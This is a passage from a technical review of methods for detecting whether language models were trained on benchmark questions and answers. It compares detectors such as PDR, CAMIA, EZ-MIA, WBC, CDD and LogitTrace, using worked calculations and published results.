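The context explanation makes several predictions that other explanations don't. All of them concern models fine-tuned on both the question and the answer.

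1. **Late question tokens should behave like answer tokens.** The gain in log-probability from training should rise over the question's opening and then continue smoothly into the answer, after allowing for how predictable each token was beforehand. A sudden jump where the answer begins would suggest a different cause, such as the answer's format. Wu and colleagues' results come closest to a test, but they concern pretraining and use success rates instead of log-probabilities. Wang and colleagues' completion test doesn't count, because their training left the question out of the loss.

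2. **An identifying label should restore recall of the opening.** If each question followed its own code number in training, the code would carry the 5.3 nats, and the first word could be as predictable as the answer. A shared label such as "Question:" shouldn't help, because it doesn't identify the item. There are suggestive cases. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a programming problem from its identifier, and Zawalski and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recreated questions from a benchmark's name alone. Neither case measures how much the label improved recall of the opening words.

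3. **Putting the answer first should reverse the effect.** The total cost stays at 5.3 nats in either order. A distinctive program placed before its problem would carry all of it, and the problem's text would then be easy to predict. A single letter can't identify an item. If the four letters were equally common, the letter would cost ln 4, or 1.4 nats, and the question would still cost 3.9. The reversal should therefore be clear for programs and only partial for multiple-choice questions. If the answer stayed easier even in first place, its own predictability would be a better explanation. None of these studies tried this.

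4. **More distinct items should make openings harder and leave answers alone.** Doubling the number of equally common training texts should add ln 2, or 0.7 nats, to the cost of each question. The two experiments by Yax and colleagues differ in the number of competing openings, but also in the models, questions and kinds of training, so they can't serve as a test.

These tests would have to include the lowest learning rate, because LogProber failed there. If light training at that rate greatly raised the probability of the answer's tokens but barely raised that of the question's last tokens, a lack of context could not be the reason, because both would have had a long context.

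## Does easier recall mean easier detection?

Text that is easier to recall isn't necessarily easier to detect. Detection depends on how much training raised a token's probability, and a long context can make that probability high even in a model that never trained on the item.

### The gap that training leaves

The table compares three invented tokens. The gap is the log-probability from a model that trained on the item minus the log-probability from a model that didn't.

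| Token | Probability with training | Probability without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early word of the question | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 nats |
| A late, predictable word of the question | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.09 nats |
| An answer that nobody could infer from the question | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 nats |

The late word is the easiest to recall but by far the hardest to detect. The trained model still usually fails to predict the early word, yet that word provides about 30 times as much evidence as the late word. The answer is easy to both recall and detect. It has a long context, but only a model that has seen the answer before can use that context to predict it, as when a question asks for an arbitrary serial number. Context therefore helps detection only where the text is hard to predict without training.

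The gap also has a ceiling, because no probability can exceed 1:

gap ≤ −ln(probability without training)

The gap cannot exceed 0.11 nats for the late word, 3.0 nats for the answer, or 3.9 nats for the early word, however thoroughly the model memorises them.

Even a perfectly trained model can't predict a question's opening words with certainty, because nothing before them identifies the question. This leaves 5.3 nats of loss in the Qwen2.5 experiment, but it weakens a question-based detector less than the conjecture suggests. Suppose a 50-token question has a loss of 2 nats per token under an untrained model, or 100 nats in total. Perfect training would reduce the loss by 94.7 nats, so the lack of context at the start removes only about 5% of the available evidence. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.05 under the untrained model could provide at most 3 nats of evidence.

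### The spread between items

A gap is useful only if it is large compared with the ordinary variation between items. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Then:

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the given value. With a gap of 0.5, the AUROC is only 64% when the standard deviation is 1, but 92% when it is 0.25.

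A reference model helps because it removes much of the variation in how predictable the texts are. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured the improvement on Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on news articles. Loss alone had an AUROC of 58%, and subtracting the loss under the original model raised it to 80%.

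Length also makes text easier to detect. If tokens vary independently, the separation between the two groups grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With a gap of 0.1 nats per token and a standard deviation of 1 nat, one token gives an AUROC of 53% and 100 tokens give 76%. A long question can therefore be easier to detect than a short answer, even if each of its tokens is weaker evidence.

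### Evidence that the opening is the most informative part

The paper that introduced positional decay reweighting (PDR) is the best evidence against the conjecture. Like Yax and colleagues, Liu and colleagues start from the fact that a model is most uncertain when it has little context, but they conclude that training is easiest to detect in the opening.

Their argument draws on information theory, where extra information can't, on average, increase uncertainty about a given quantity. They acknowledge that this doesn't strictly apply to text, because the model predicts a different token at each position. They therefore measured the entropy of a model's predictions on several kinds of text, and found that it started high and dropped sharply. High confidence in an early token is then stronger evidence that the model was trained on the text than the same confidence later on, when a model could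 be confident without having seen the text. On Wikipedia passages, the log-probabilities that LLaMA-13B gave to members and non-members differed most at the beginning and grew closer as the text went on.

PDR multiplies each token's score by a weight that decreases through the text. The table shows its three versions for token t in a text of T tokens. The last two columns give the weights in a text of 101 tokens, with settings that Liu and colleagues used on longer passages.

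| Version | Weight | Setting | Token 51 | Token 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − α(t − 1)/(T − 1) | α = 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−α(t − 1)) | α = 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Polynomial | (1 − (t − 1)/(T − 1))^α | α = 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

For the loss score, PDR applies the weights before averaging:

PDR loss score = (1/T) × Σ weight(t) × log p(token t | context)

For Min-K%, it first selects the least likely tokens as usual and then weights them by their original positions.

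The ten-token question from the LogProber example shows the effect. If its log-probabilities are, in order, −4, −1 and eight values of −0.1, the linear version gives a score of −0.52. Reversing the order puts the surprises at the end and changes the score to −0.06. In PDR, a surprising opening therefore counts as strong evidence that the model did not train on the text, while a surprising ending has almost no effect.

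Linear weights raised the AUROC of Min-K%++ on 128-token Wikipedia passages from 83.8% to 88.4% for LLaMA-13B, and from 73.6% to 75.9% on average over five models. On 32-token passages, which are closer in length to many test questions, the average rose only from 73.2% to 73.9%.

Unequal weights could change the results for reasons unrelated to position, so Liu and colleagues also tried the same weights in random and in reversed order. These are the AUROC values for Pythia 6.9B on passages of 128 tokens:

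| Score | Equal weights | Random order | More weight on late tokens | More weight on early tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 65.1% | 64.5% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| Reference | 63.3% | 61.8% | 58.0% | 65.1% |
| Min-20% | 69.5% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 67.8% |
| Min-20%++ | 69.8% | 66.5% | 61.0% | 72.4% |

On this data, weighting the early tokens works better than a random order for every score, and weighting the late tokens works worse. For the plain loss score, though, the difference is only about one point in each direction, and Min-20% does best with equal weights.

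The benefit is also small at low false-alarm rates. On reworded versions of the 128-token passages, linear weights raised the AUROC of Min-K%++ on Pythia 6.9B from 65.9% to 72.2%, but the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% rose only from 18.0% to 18.7%.

### Why the opening may look more informative than it is

The Wikipedia benchmark, WikiMIA, separates members from non-members by date. The non-members are about events that happened after the models were trained, so their text may be harder for the models to predict. This effect could easily be strongest at the start of an article, which usually names the subject and gives the date. The large early gap might then come partly from unfamiliar facts.

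Results on the MIMIR benchmark are consistent with this. Its members and non-members come from the same sources, which removes most of the difference in date and style. Linear weights raised the average AUROC only from 55.4% to 55.8% for Min-K%++ and from 54.4% to 54.6% for the loss score. Even these averages exclude two of the seven kinds of text, arXiv papers and Hacker News discussions, because their irregular structure doesn't suit the method.

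PDR also uses position as a stand-in for predictability, which works poorly for a question followed by its answer. The answer comes last, so linear weights would give it almost no influence on the score, even though the answer token has the largest gap in the first table.

Weights based directly on uncertainty would avoid this problem, but they gave mixed results. When Liu and colleagues weighted each position by its average entropy over the whole dataset, the loss score in the Pythia test reached 66.4%, slightly better than with linear weights. When they used each text's own entropy, it fell to 63.2%. They attribute the drop to how much entropy fluctuates within a single text. Another possible reason is that memorising a token lowers the model's uncertainty about it, so these weights may favour the tokens it hasn't memorised.

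### How context changes the gap

Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern to PDR's in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. They compared the average loss of members and non-members at each position. The two differed clearly over the first 100 tokens but much less over the last 100. Their detector, CAMIA, combines several measures of how the loss changes over a text, and they included the average loss over an opening stretch for this reason.

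Another measure, the slope of a straight line fitted to the losses, is more consistent with the context explanation. It measures how quickly the text becomes easier to predict. In one pair of web texts, the loss fell by 0.016 nats per token for the member and by only 0.001 for the non-member. Chang and colleagues suggest that a member becomes increasingly familiar to the model as the text continues, which is close to what Yax and colleagues propose. But this is a single pair, and detection on general web text was poor, with CAMIA's AUROC no higher than 55% on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

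They also put a copy of a text in front of itself and measured how much the loss on the text fell. For arXiv papers, the loss fell less for members than for non-members. The model already predicted members fairly well, while the copy gave it much of the help with non-members that training would have given. Here, the extra context made both groups easier to predict and narrowed the gap between their losses.

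CAMIA's best results have a similar weakness to PDR's. On arXiv papers, with the smallest Pythia model, CAMIA had a hit rate of 23% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with about 7% for the loss score. But Chang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of the texts alone, without the language model, and its AUROC on the arXiv papers was 73%, the same as the loss score's. The wording may not explain all of CAMIA's success, since the word classifier had no hits at the 1% false-alarm rate. On Hacker News discussions, the word classifier's AUROC was 52%, close to chance, while CAMIA's was about 60%.

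### Which tokens reveal fine-tuning

PDR and CAMIA mostly concern pretraining, where a model may see a text only once among billions of others. Fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace. Ilić and colleagues found the clearest evidence at tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. Their detector, EZ-MIA, works as follows:

1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and the original model.
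2. Keep only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most likely token isn't the real one.
3. At these positions, add up all the increases in the real token's log-probability, and separately all the decreases.
4. Divide the total increase by the total decrease.

For example, if the changes at five such positions are +0.8, +0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, the score is 1.2/0.4 = 3. A higher score is stronger evidence of training.

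The reasoning resembles the argument about ceilings, since a model has little room to improve on a token it already predicts with confidence. In a test on GPT-2 XL, the score had an AUROC of 89.5% when computed at tokens the model predicted wrongly and 79.7% at those it predicted correctly.

This selection suits light training better than heavy training. If training raises the probability of an answer token from 0.05 to 0.95, the model predicts it correctly, so EZ-MIA leaves out one of the most informative tokens. In the GPT-2 XL test, the model still mispredicted about half of all tokens after fine-tuning. A thoroughly memorised question might have errors only in its opening words, and a memorised answer might have none. Ilić and colleagues recommend treating a text without errors as a member.

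Training strength mattered far more than the choice of tokens. The table gives EZ-MIA's results on XSum, a set of news articles, after three epochs or fewer.

| Model | What the training changed | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Whole model | 99.3% | 82.6% |
| GPT-2 | Adapter only | 55.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | Whole model | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | Adapter only | 83.5% | 7.7% |
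| Llama 2 7B | Whole model | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapter only | 84.0% | 17.6% |

Adapters leave a much weaker trace, as they did in Sela's experiments, although the difference shrinks in larger models. The comparison probably exaggerates this difference, because both kinds of training used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, about a tenth of the best rate for adapters in O'Neill and colleagues' tests. Still, 10⁻⁴ is 20 times the lowest rate in the Qwen2.5 experiment.

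### Most of the improvement isn't memorisation

Fine-tuning also improves a model's predictions on similar texts it hasn't seen. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B for three epochs on 10,000 synthetic texts in the style of Khan Academy, an educational website, and held out another 10,000 as non-members.

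The loss fell by an average of 0.393 nats per token on the members and 0.331 on the non-members. About 84% of the improvement on members therefore didn't depend on training on those particular texts, which left a detector a gap of only 0.062 nats per token to use. A before-and-after comparison of leaked questions and answers needs clean items too, because the model may only have learned the format of the questions or the style of the answers.

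The tokens whose predictions improved most were poor evidence that a text had been used in training. They were mainly words common to the whole dataset, which became easier to predict in both members and non-members. Members and non-members differed most clearly at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the original model did. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning must lower the probability of some words to make room for the dataset's typical vocabulary, but lowers it less for words in the training texts.

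A few tokens with extreme values can easily hide such small differences in an average. Chen and colleagues' detector, WBC (Window-Based Comparison), therefore slides a short window along the text and checks whether the total loss in each window is lower under the fine-tuned model than under the original. The score is the share of windows where the fine-tuned model's loss is lower, averaged over ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens.

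For example, suppose the loss improves by 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −3 nats over seven tokens. The average is −0.31, which suggests the model did not train on the text. But with windows of three tokens, the loss improves in four of the five windows, because the last token affects only one of them.

On the Khan Academy texts, WBC had an AUROC of 83.7%, compared with 70.3% for a detector that divides one model's average loss by the other's. With four-token windows alone, the AUROC was 83.4%, but with 32-token windows alone it was only 70.2%.

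Chen and colleagues also cut the texts to different lengths, which roughly tests whether the evidence is mainly in the opening. WBC's AUROC was 60.6% with only the first 64 tokens and 83.3% with 512. If all tokens were equally informative and independent, eight times as many would increase the separation between the groups by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Under the normal model above, these AUROC values correspond to an increase by a factor of about 3.6.

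The later tokens therefore seem to have been at least as informative as the first 64, which is hard to reconcile with PDR's account. However, the improvement levelled off after 384 tokens, where the AUROC was already 82.5%. A better test would compare the first 64 tokens with 64 later tokens from the same texts.

EZ-MIA and WBC both score a text as a whole, and their main experiments use prose and code rather than leaked benchmark items, so they don't show whether a question or its answer is easier to detect. A single-letter answer would also be too short for WBC, whose smallest window is two tokens, while the question before it could provide dozens of windows. Wang and colleagues scored the two parts separately, but they left the question out of the training loss.

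### How detectable training data is now

Detection remains difficult when members and non-members are comparable. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the public training data of the OLMo 2 models, covering pretraining, a later stage of training on selected data, and post-training. They matched members and non-members by wording, and by date and quality where they could. They rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A classifier given only the words did no better than guessing, so the results don't have the problem that affects WikiMIA.

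Of the 15 detectors tested that need no labelled examples, Zlib had the best average AUROC, at 68%. Zlib is an old and simple score that compares a text's loss with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Of the three detectors that learn from labelled examples, a version of CAMIA did best, also at 68%. Min-K%++, which benefited most from PDR on WikiMIA, reached only 56%, compared with 66% for the simpler Min-K%. CDD averaged 52%.

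The kind of text made a large difference to detection. The next table gives the average AUROC across detectors with an overall AUROC of at least 60%, and the number of times each member appeared in the training data.

| Data | AUROC | Appearances |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, from post-training | 90% | 1.25 |
| GSM8K, from the middle stage | 88% | 6 |
| MATH with step-by-step reasoning, from post-training | 74% | 1.5 |
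| Mathematics questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 61% | 6 |
| Mathematical web pages | 57% | 1 |
| Filtered general web pages | 62% | 9 |

Repetition doesn't explain the pattern, since the general web pages appeared most often and were much harder to detect than GSM8K. Nor is it enough for a text to be about mathematics. The easiest sets to detect are collections of problems written or selected for training and testing models. (The model may have learned the post-training version of GSM8K partly from the middle stage, because both draw on the same collection.)

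Shi and colleagues did not establish why these sets stand out. One possibility is that word problems contain many arbitrary names and numbers, which are hard to predict without training, and their uniform format keeps variation between items small. Both would raise the AUROC. The main results give one value per dataset, so they don't show how much of the evidence comes from the questions rather than the solutions.

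The detector ReCaLL puts a non-member in front of each text and measures how much the model's predictions change. It relies on this context disrupting the prediction of members more than that of non-members. On the same GSM8K problems, its AUROC was only 10%, so it usually ranked members below non-members. Shi and colleagues explain that the extra problem served as an example of the format and helped the model predict the members. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 90%, but an outsider would need to know in advance whether to reverse it.

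## Can a memorised answer be told from one the model could work out?

A confident answer is weak evidence of memorisation, because a capable model is also confident when it works the answer out. Yax and colleagues raise this objection to CDD and other answer-based detectors, and it is their main reason for scoring the question instead. The objection is strongest for multiple-choice tests and easy items. It matters less when the answer is long and a model could phrase it in many ways, or when a tester can compare the model with an earlier version.

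### Why questions are less exposed to the problem

Given the sequence 17817817817817817, a model that was not trained on this item might already give 8 a probability of 99%. Training on the item can then raise the answer's log-probability by at most 0.01 nats, which is too little for any detector to pick up.

The question can provide more evidence of memorisation than the answer, because ability helps a model much less in predicting which question somebody wrote than in answering it. Nothing before the question indicates that the sequence will use the digits 1, 7 and 8. If each has a probability of one in ten when it first appears, the three together add 6.9 nats to the loss of a model not trained on the item, and the wording around them adds more. Training on the item can remove most of this loss.

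A model can sometimes work out part of a question too. Yax and colleagues point out that a model can predict the end of the 178 sequence once it recognises the pattern, so part of the question looks memorised. In their experience, such questions still get higher Safe Scores than contaminated ones. Formulaic questions are a more practical worry. Every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject has the same four options, so a model that has seen a few of these questions can predict much of any other.

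### How much one letter can show

A letter chosen from four carries at most two bits of information on average, and only if all four are equally likely. For a detector, the useful quantity is how much more probable training makes the letter:

evidence in bits = log₂(probability with training / probability without)

The table assumes that the trained model assigns a probability of 1 to the correct letter. The last column gives the chance that an item the model answered correctly had leaked, assuming that half of all items leaked.

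| Probability of the correct letter without training | Evidence | Chance that the item leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (an easy question) | 0.15 bits | 53% |
| 60% | 0.74 bits | 63% |
| 25% (guessing) | 2 bits | 80% |
| 5% (the model prefers another letter) | 4.3 bits | 95% |

The value in the last row exceeds two bits because the two-bit limit applies to the average over all the letters the untrained model might give. Some MMLU questions have a wrong answer key, and these are unusually informative because a capable model is unlikely to repeat the mistake unless it was trained on the key.

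Evidence also adds up over many questions. A clean model that gets each question right 90% of the time has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of answering 100 independent questions perfectly. But this calculation requires knowing how well the model would have done without the leak, which is usually what the tester is trying to find out.

### Testing the options instead of the letter

The options offer much more evidence than the answer letter. If the four options have 40 tokens in total, and a model that wasn't trained on them has a loss of 2 nats per token, they could provide up to 80 nats, compared with 1.4 for a guessed letter. The order of the options alone could provide up to 3.2 nats, since there are 24 possible orders.

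Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, compared both approaches in a controlled experiment. They used four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. For each model and benchmark, they chose 600 items that the model had answered wrongly and found harder than average to predict. They trained the model on 300 of these for ten epochs, using adapters, and kept the other 300 as clean items. Their main tests were:

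- **Semi-half.** Show the model only the last seven words of the question, with all the options. Flag the item if the model still chooses the correct letter.
- **Permutation.** Measure the probability of the options' text in all 24 orders. Flag the item if the original order is the most probable.
- **Permutation-Q.** Do the same with two options at a time, which gives 12 ordered pairs. Flag the item if the first two options in their original order are the most probable pair.
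- **N-gram.** Give the model the question and any earlier options, and have it write the next option. Flag the item if it closely reproduces at least one of the four.

The table gives the range over the four models. The false-alarm rates are a reconstruction from the published precision and hit rates.

| Test | MMLU: hit rate | MMLU: false alarms | HellaSwag: hit rate | HellaSwag: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
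| Semi-half | 41–71% | 21–37% | 62–90% | 41–64% |
| Permutation | 87–99% | 24–36% | 67–97% | 5% |
| Permutation-Q | 99–100% | 30–40% | 85–100% | 7–12% |
| N-gram | 98–100% | 25–41% | 92–100% | 0% |

Semi-half is the only test that relies on the letter, and it did worst. Its F1 scores were between 0.51 and 0.71, compared with 0.82 to 1.00 for the n-gram test. The design even favoured semi-half, because every model had initially answered all its items wrongly and so started with no confidence in the correct letter.

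On HellaSwag, the two permutation tests had false alarms at about the rates expected by chance, 1 in 24 (4%) and 1 in 12 (8%). On MMLU, the rates were several times as high. MMLU's options often follow a natural order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, and any competent model will assign a higher probability to that order. The n-gram test probably has the same problem, since a model given the options 10, 20 and 30 can predict 40. The confidence objection therefore also applies to options that a model can work out.

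The options come before the answer, so they belong to the question by Braun's definition, and the better tests in this experiment are closer to question-based detectors. Their success fits the idea that the best evidence comes from tokens that are hard to infer but follow a long context that helps a trained model recall them. It doesn't show that this evidence is still present after light training, because most of the trained parameters had a learning rate 100 times the lowest one in the Qwen2.5 experiment.

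Hidayat and colleagues then applied the n-gram test to the full benchmarks and several released models. They removed every item that at least one model both reproduced in part and answered correctly. This removed 46.6% of MMLU but only 0.38% of HellaSwag. With false-alarm rates of 25% to 41% on MMLU, many of the removed questions may never have leaked. (Those rates come from models that had just trained on MMLU questions, so they may be lower for other models.)

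### Options without answers, and answers without options

A model can give a benchmark's correct answers without being able to reproduce its options. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* with an earlier n-gram test, which scored how accurately a model generated all the options of a question. They trained Llama 3 8B on test questions either in English or in translation, then tested it in English.

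| Leaked version | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: n-gram score | MathQA: accuracy | MathQA: n-gram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 10% | 42% | 8% |
| English | 98% | 73% | 98% | 45% |
| French | 79% | 2% | 95% | 8% |
| Spanish | 81% | 2% | 94% | 7% |

After training on the French version, the model answered 95% of the English MathQA questions correctly, but its n-gram score was no higher than before. It had learned the answers but not the English wording. A detector that looks for a question's exact wording would probably miss this leak too.

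Models can also get questions wrong that they seem to have memorised. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, gave models five example questions, then tested whether they could reproduce an MMLU question's options exactly from the question. Three older models with 7 billion parameters could each do this for 6.5% to 7% of the questions. Their accuracy on those questions was on average 47.2% lower than on the rest. Hidayat and colleagues also found that models often got flagged MMLU questions wrong. Accuracy ranged from 39% for a DeepSeek model to 96% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

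Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that the more a model memorises, the worse it becomes at solving problems, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The questions whose options the model could reproduce may differ from the others. For example, more of them may have numerical options, which are easy to guess even when the problem is hard. The researchers excluded questions with repeated options and argue that most of the memorised questions were fairly simple, but this doesn't make the two groups comparable.

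They also sorted questions by a memorisation score and a capability score, and reported correlations of about −0.8 between the two. But they calculated these correlations only on questions where one score is high and the other low, and selecting questions this way would produce a strong negative correlation in almost any data. It is safer to conclude that when a model reproduces the options, this is evidence that it has memorised the question, but only weak evidence about whether it has memorised the correct letter.

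### When fine-tuning makes a model repeat itself

Longer answers carry more information than a single letter. A worked solution or a program has dozens of tokens, and a model could usually write it in many ways, so repeatedly producing the same version is much better evidence of memorisation than giving the correct letter. But training on an item doesn't always make a model repeat one version.

Sela tested when it does, using three small Pythia models. He added 1, 5 or 10 copies of each leaked item to the training data and counted a detector as better than chance if its accuracy exceeded 55%. For the largest model after three epochs, CDD beat chance in only 7 of 27 conditions, while perplexity on the question did so in 26 and Min-20% on the question in 25. The table gives the accuracies on GSM8K.

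| Fine-tuning | CDD: 1 copy | CDD: 5 copies | CDD: 10 copies | Perplexity: 1 copy | Perplexity: 5 copies | Perplexity: 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 8 | 50% | 50% | 51% | 58% | 63% | 78% |
| Adapter, rank 256 | 50% | 59% | 92% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole model | 50% | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CDD works only when the model's answers collapse, meaning that random sampling keeps producing nearly the same text. More training can make up for a small adapter. With ten copies, extending training from 3 to 20 epochs raised CDD's accuracy for the rank-8 adapter from 51% to 92%. Larger models' answers also collapsed more readily. With the rank-256 adapter, ten copies and 20 epochs, accuracy was 64% for the smallest model and 92.5% for the largest.

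Sela argues that the absolute number of trainable parameters is the deciding factor in adapter training. That would explain why CDD worked for Dong and colleagues, who used much larger models. But Sela's own results show this can't be the whole explanation. Training all 160 million parameters of the middle model for three epochs left CDD's AUROC at 50%, whereas an adapter with 25 million parameters on the largest model reached 93%. The size of the original model seems to matter too.

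Changing CDD's settings did not help where the answers hadn't collapsed. Sela tried 14 settings of the distance threshold, the temperature and the number of samples, and CDD never exceeded 53% for the largest model with the rank-8 adapter. Another answer-based method might still work there. The training loss in that condition fell from 2.35 to 1.26, so the correct answers may well have become more probable, but Sela did not compute a likelihood score on the answers, which could have revealed this.

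### Why light training can be enough for a confident model

Sela found that CDD started working abruptly, only after the training loss fell below about 0.5. Some abruptness is expected, because the chance of repeating an answer is the product of its token probabilities. The table extends the earlier example of a 100-token answer whose tokens all have the same probability. As before, only exact matches count.

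| Probability of each token | Log-probability per token | Chance that one sample matches | Chance that at least one of 50 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.20 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 60% | −0.51 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 90% | −0.11 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 99% | −0.01 | 37% | practically 100% |

Raising each token's probability from 30% to 60% would clearly change a likelihood score, but CDD would not detect it. When token probabilities are close to 100%, even a small change has a large effect on CDD's result.

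This could explain why Qwen2.5 and the small Pythia models gave opposite results. At the lowest learning rate, CDD flagged about 46% of Qwen2.5's answers to clean programming problems and 97% of its answers to leaked ones. Under the table's assumptions, those rates correspond to probabilities of 95.7% and 97.3% per token, a difference of less than 0.02 nats. Light training could plausibly have that effect on a model that was already confident, whereas Sela's small models started from varied and mostly wrong answers and needed a much larger change.

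On this account, CDD can still detect leaked answers after light training because the model was already close to repeating itself. But a model that confident also repeats itself on many clean problems, which causes CDD's false alarms. This would explain the Qwen2.5 result without assuming that the model had memorised the answers in full, or that the question's opening was too hard to recall.

The calculation is only an illustration. Real token probabilities vary within an answer, and CDD also accepts near matches.

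### Comparing the model with its earlier self

The most direct way to answer the confidence objection is to ask the same question of the model before it was fine-tuned. In the 178 example, both versions answer 8 with near certainty, so the comparison does not wrongly flag the answer as memorised.

The comparison can't reveal leaks of items that the model could already answer. These missed leaks matter little for judging a benchmark score, because a leak hardly inflates the score on questions that the model would have got right anyway. They matter more to someone who wants to know whether a developer broke the rules.

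A rise in confidence doesn't prove a leak either, so the tester still has to subtract the average change on comparable clean items.

For detectors that see only generated text, Sela mentions but did not try statistical tests that compare two sets of samples. These tests could detect a shift in the model's answers even if the model never repeats itself. They need a set of reference answers, which the earlier model could supply.

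### Changing the question

When no earlier version is available, a tester can change the item and see whether the model still answers it correctly. A model that can work out the answer should handle new wording, while one that has memorised the original may not. It is hard to change the text without also changing the problem's difficulty.

Xu, Hu and colleagues used language models to reduce each MMLU question to an entity, an attribute and any necessary context. Of the questions these models could answer in at least one form, original or rewritten, they answered about 90% correctly in both. The rest were split fairly evenly between those answered only in the original form and those answered only in the rewritten form, so the rewriting seems to have preserved most of the difficulty. However, only about 4,300 to 4,600 of some 14,000 questions passed the quality checks in these tests.

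Yao and colleagues proposed replacing the wrong options of each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the question easier for a model that can work out the answer, because many of the new options have nothing to do with the subject. A model that has memorised the benchmark may choose wrongly, because it has memorised every option as a correct answer. A drop in accuracy is therefore hard to blame on difficulty. They report that this test exposed the translated leaks that other methods missed.

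Success on a changed question doesn't rule out memorisation, though. Llama 3 8B answered 95% of the English MathQA questions correctly after training only on French text, so what a model learns from leaked items can survive a complete change of wording.

### Looking inside the model

Finally, a recalled answer may form differently inside the model from one it works out. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state after each layer into a provisional prediction. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to mathematical problems with numerical answers. It records how probable each digit is after every layer at the start of the answer, and a small neural network classifies the pattern as contaminated or clean. On contaminated problems, the models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers than on clean ones.

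The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on original and altered problems. Each cell lists the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate. The completion test checks whether the model can finish a problem's text word for word.

| Detector | Original | Rephrased | Translated into French | Small edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion test | 100% / 12% | 17% / 4% | 12% / 3% | 16% / 3% |
| Perplexity | 88% / 1% | 29% / 0% | 11% / 1% | 19% / 0% |
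| CDD | 65% / 28% | 63% / 45% | 26% / 17% | 59% / 39% |
| LogitTrace | 96% / 6% | 63% / 2% | 20% / 2% | 60% / 2% |

LogitTrace copes with rephrasing much better than the two detectors that depend on the original wording, and it has far fewer false alarms than CDD. (The completion test's 100% is true by construction, because He and colleagues used that test to select the contaminated problems.)

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the contaminated problems came from older AIME papers and MATH-500, while the clean ones came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. These benchmarks differ in difficulty and answer format, so a classifier could learn to recognise the benchmark or the model's confidence. When the researchers applied a trained detector to MMLU's mathematics questions, it flagged 94.9% of them, and the model was 33 percentage points more accurate on the flagged questions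 than on the rest. They interpret this as support for the method, but a detector that measured only confidence would give the same result.

In a second experiment, which avoids the difference between benchmarks, He and colleagues kept the detector fixed and trained a model on a set of problems for 32 epochs, using adapters of different sizes.

| Training | Problems completed word for word | Problems flagged by LogitTrace |
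|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| Adapter, rank 512 | 78.5% | 45.1% |

Training clearly changed how the answers formed. With the smallest adapter, the completion rate rose by about 9 percentage points and the share of flagged problems by about 13, so neither memorised questions nor memorised answers were clearly easier to detect. With the largest adapter, LogitTrace still missed more than half of the problems. The experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the trained models, so some of the increase in flagged problems could reflect greater confidence on mathematical problems in general.

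Braun (2026) explains why the confidence objection can also apply to a model's internal signals. He examines linear probes, which classify by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. A probe that reads the state after the answer can learn to detect the model's confidence in that answer. Contamination makes models answer correctly more often, so such a probe might separate leaked from clean items well, but only by detecting the higher accuracy that contamination was supposed to explain.

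Braun's remedy is to read the state before the answer begins. This hides the correct answer from the probe but not all of the model's confidence, because by the last layers at the end of the question, the model has already formed its prediction for the first token of the answer. Averaging the state over the whole question, which Braun recommends as an additional check, should reduce this problem.

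He also requires that nobody be able to tell from the text alone which items are suspect and which are clean. LogitTrace's main comparison doesn't meet this condition. An earlier linear probe did well on WikiMIA, where members and non-members differ in date. It did much worse on models whose developers had deliberately added some benchmark items to the training data and held out comparable clean ones. Its AUROC there was only 54.0% for items added once and 51.9% for items added twice, and the likelihood scores were also close to chance.

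Braun's more careful method found no contamination in those models either. One of his tests initially gave a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence, but this rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for uncertainty in his correction for differences between the texts. One or two exposures may leave too little trace for a linear probe to find. Braun leaves open whether models have any internal signal of familiarity separate from their ability to answer.
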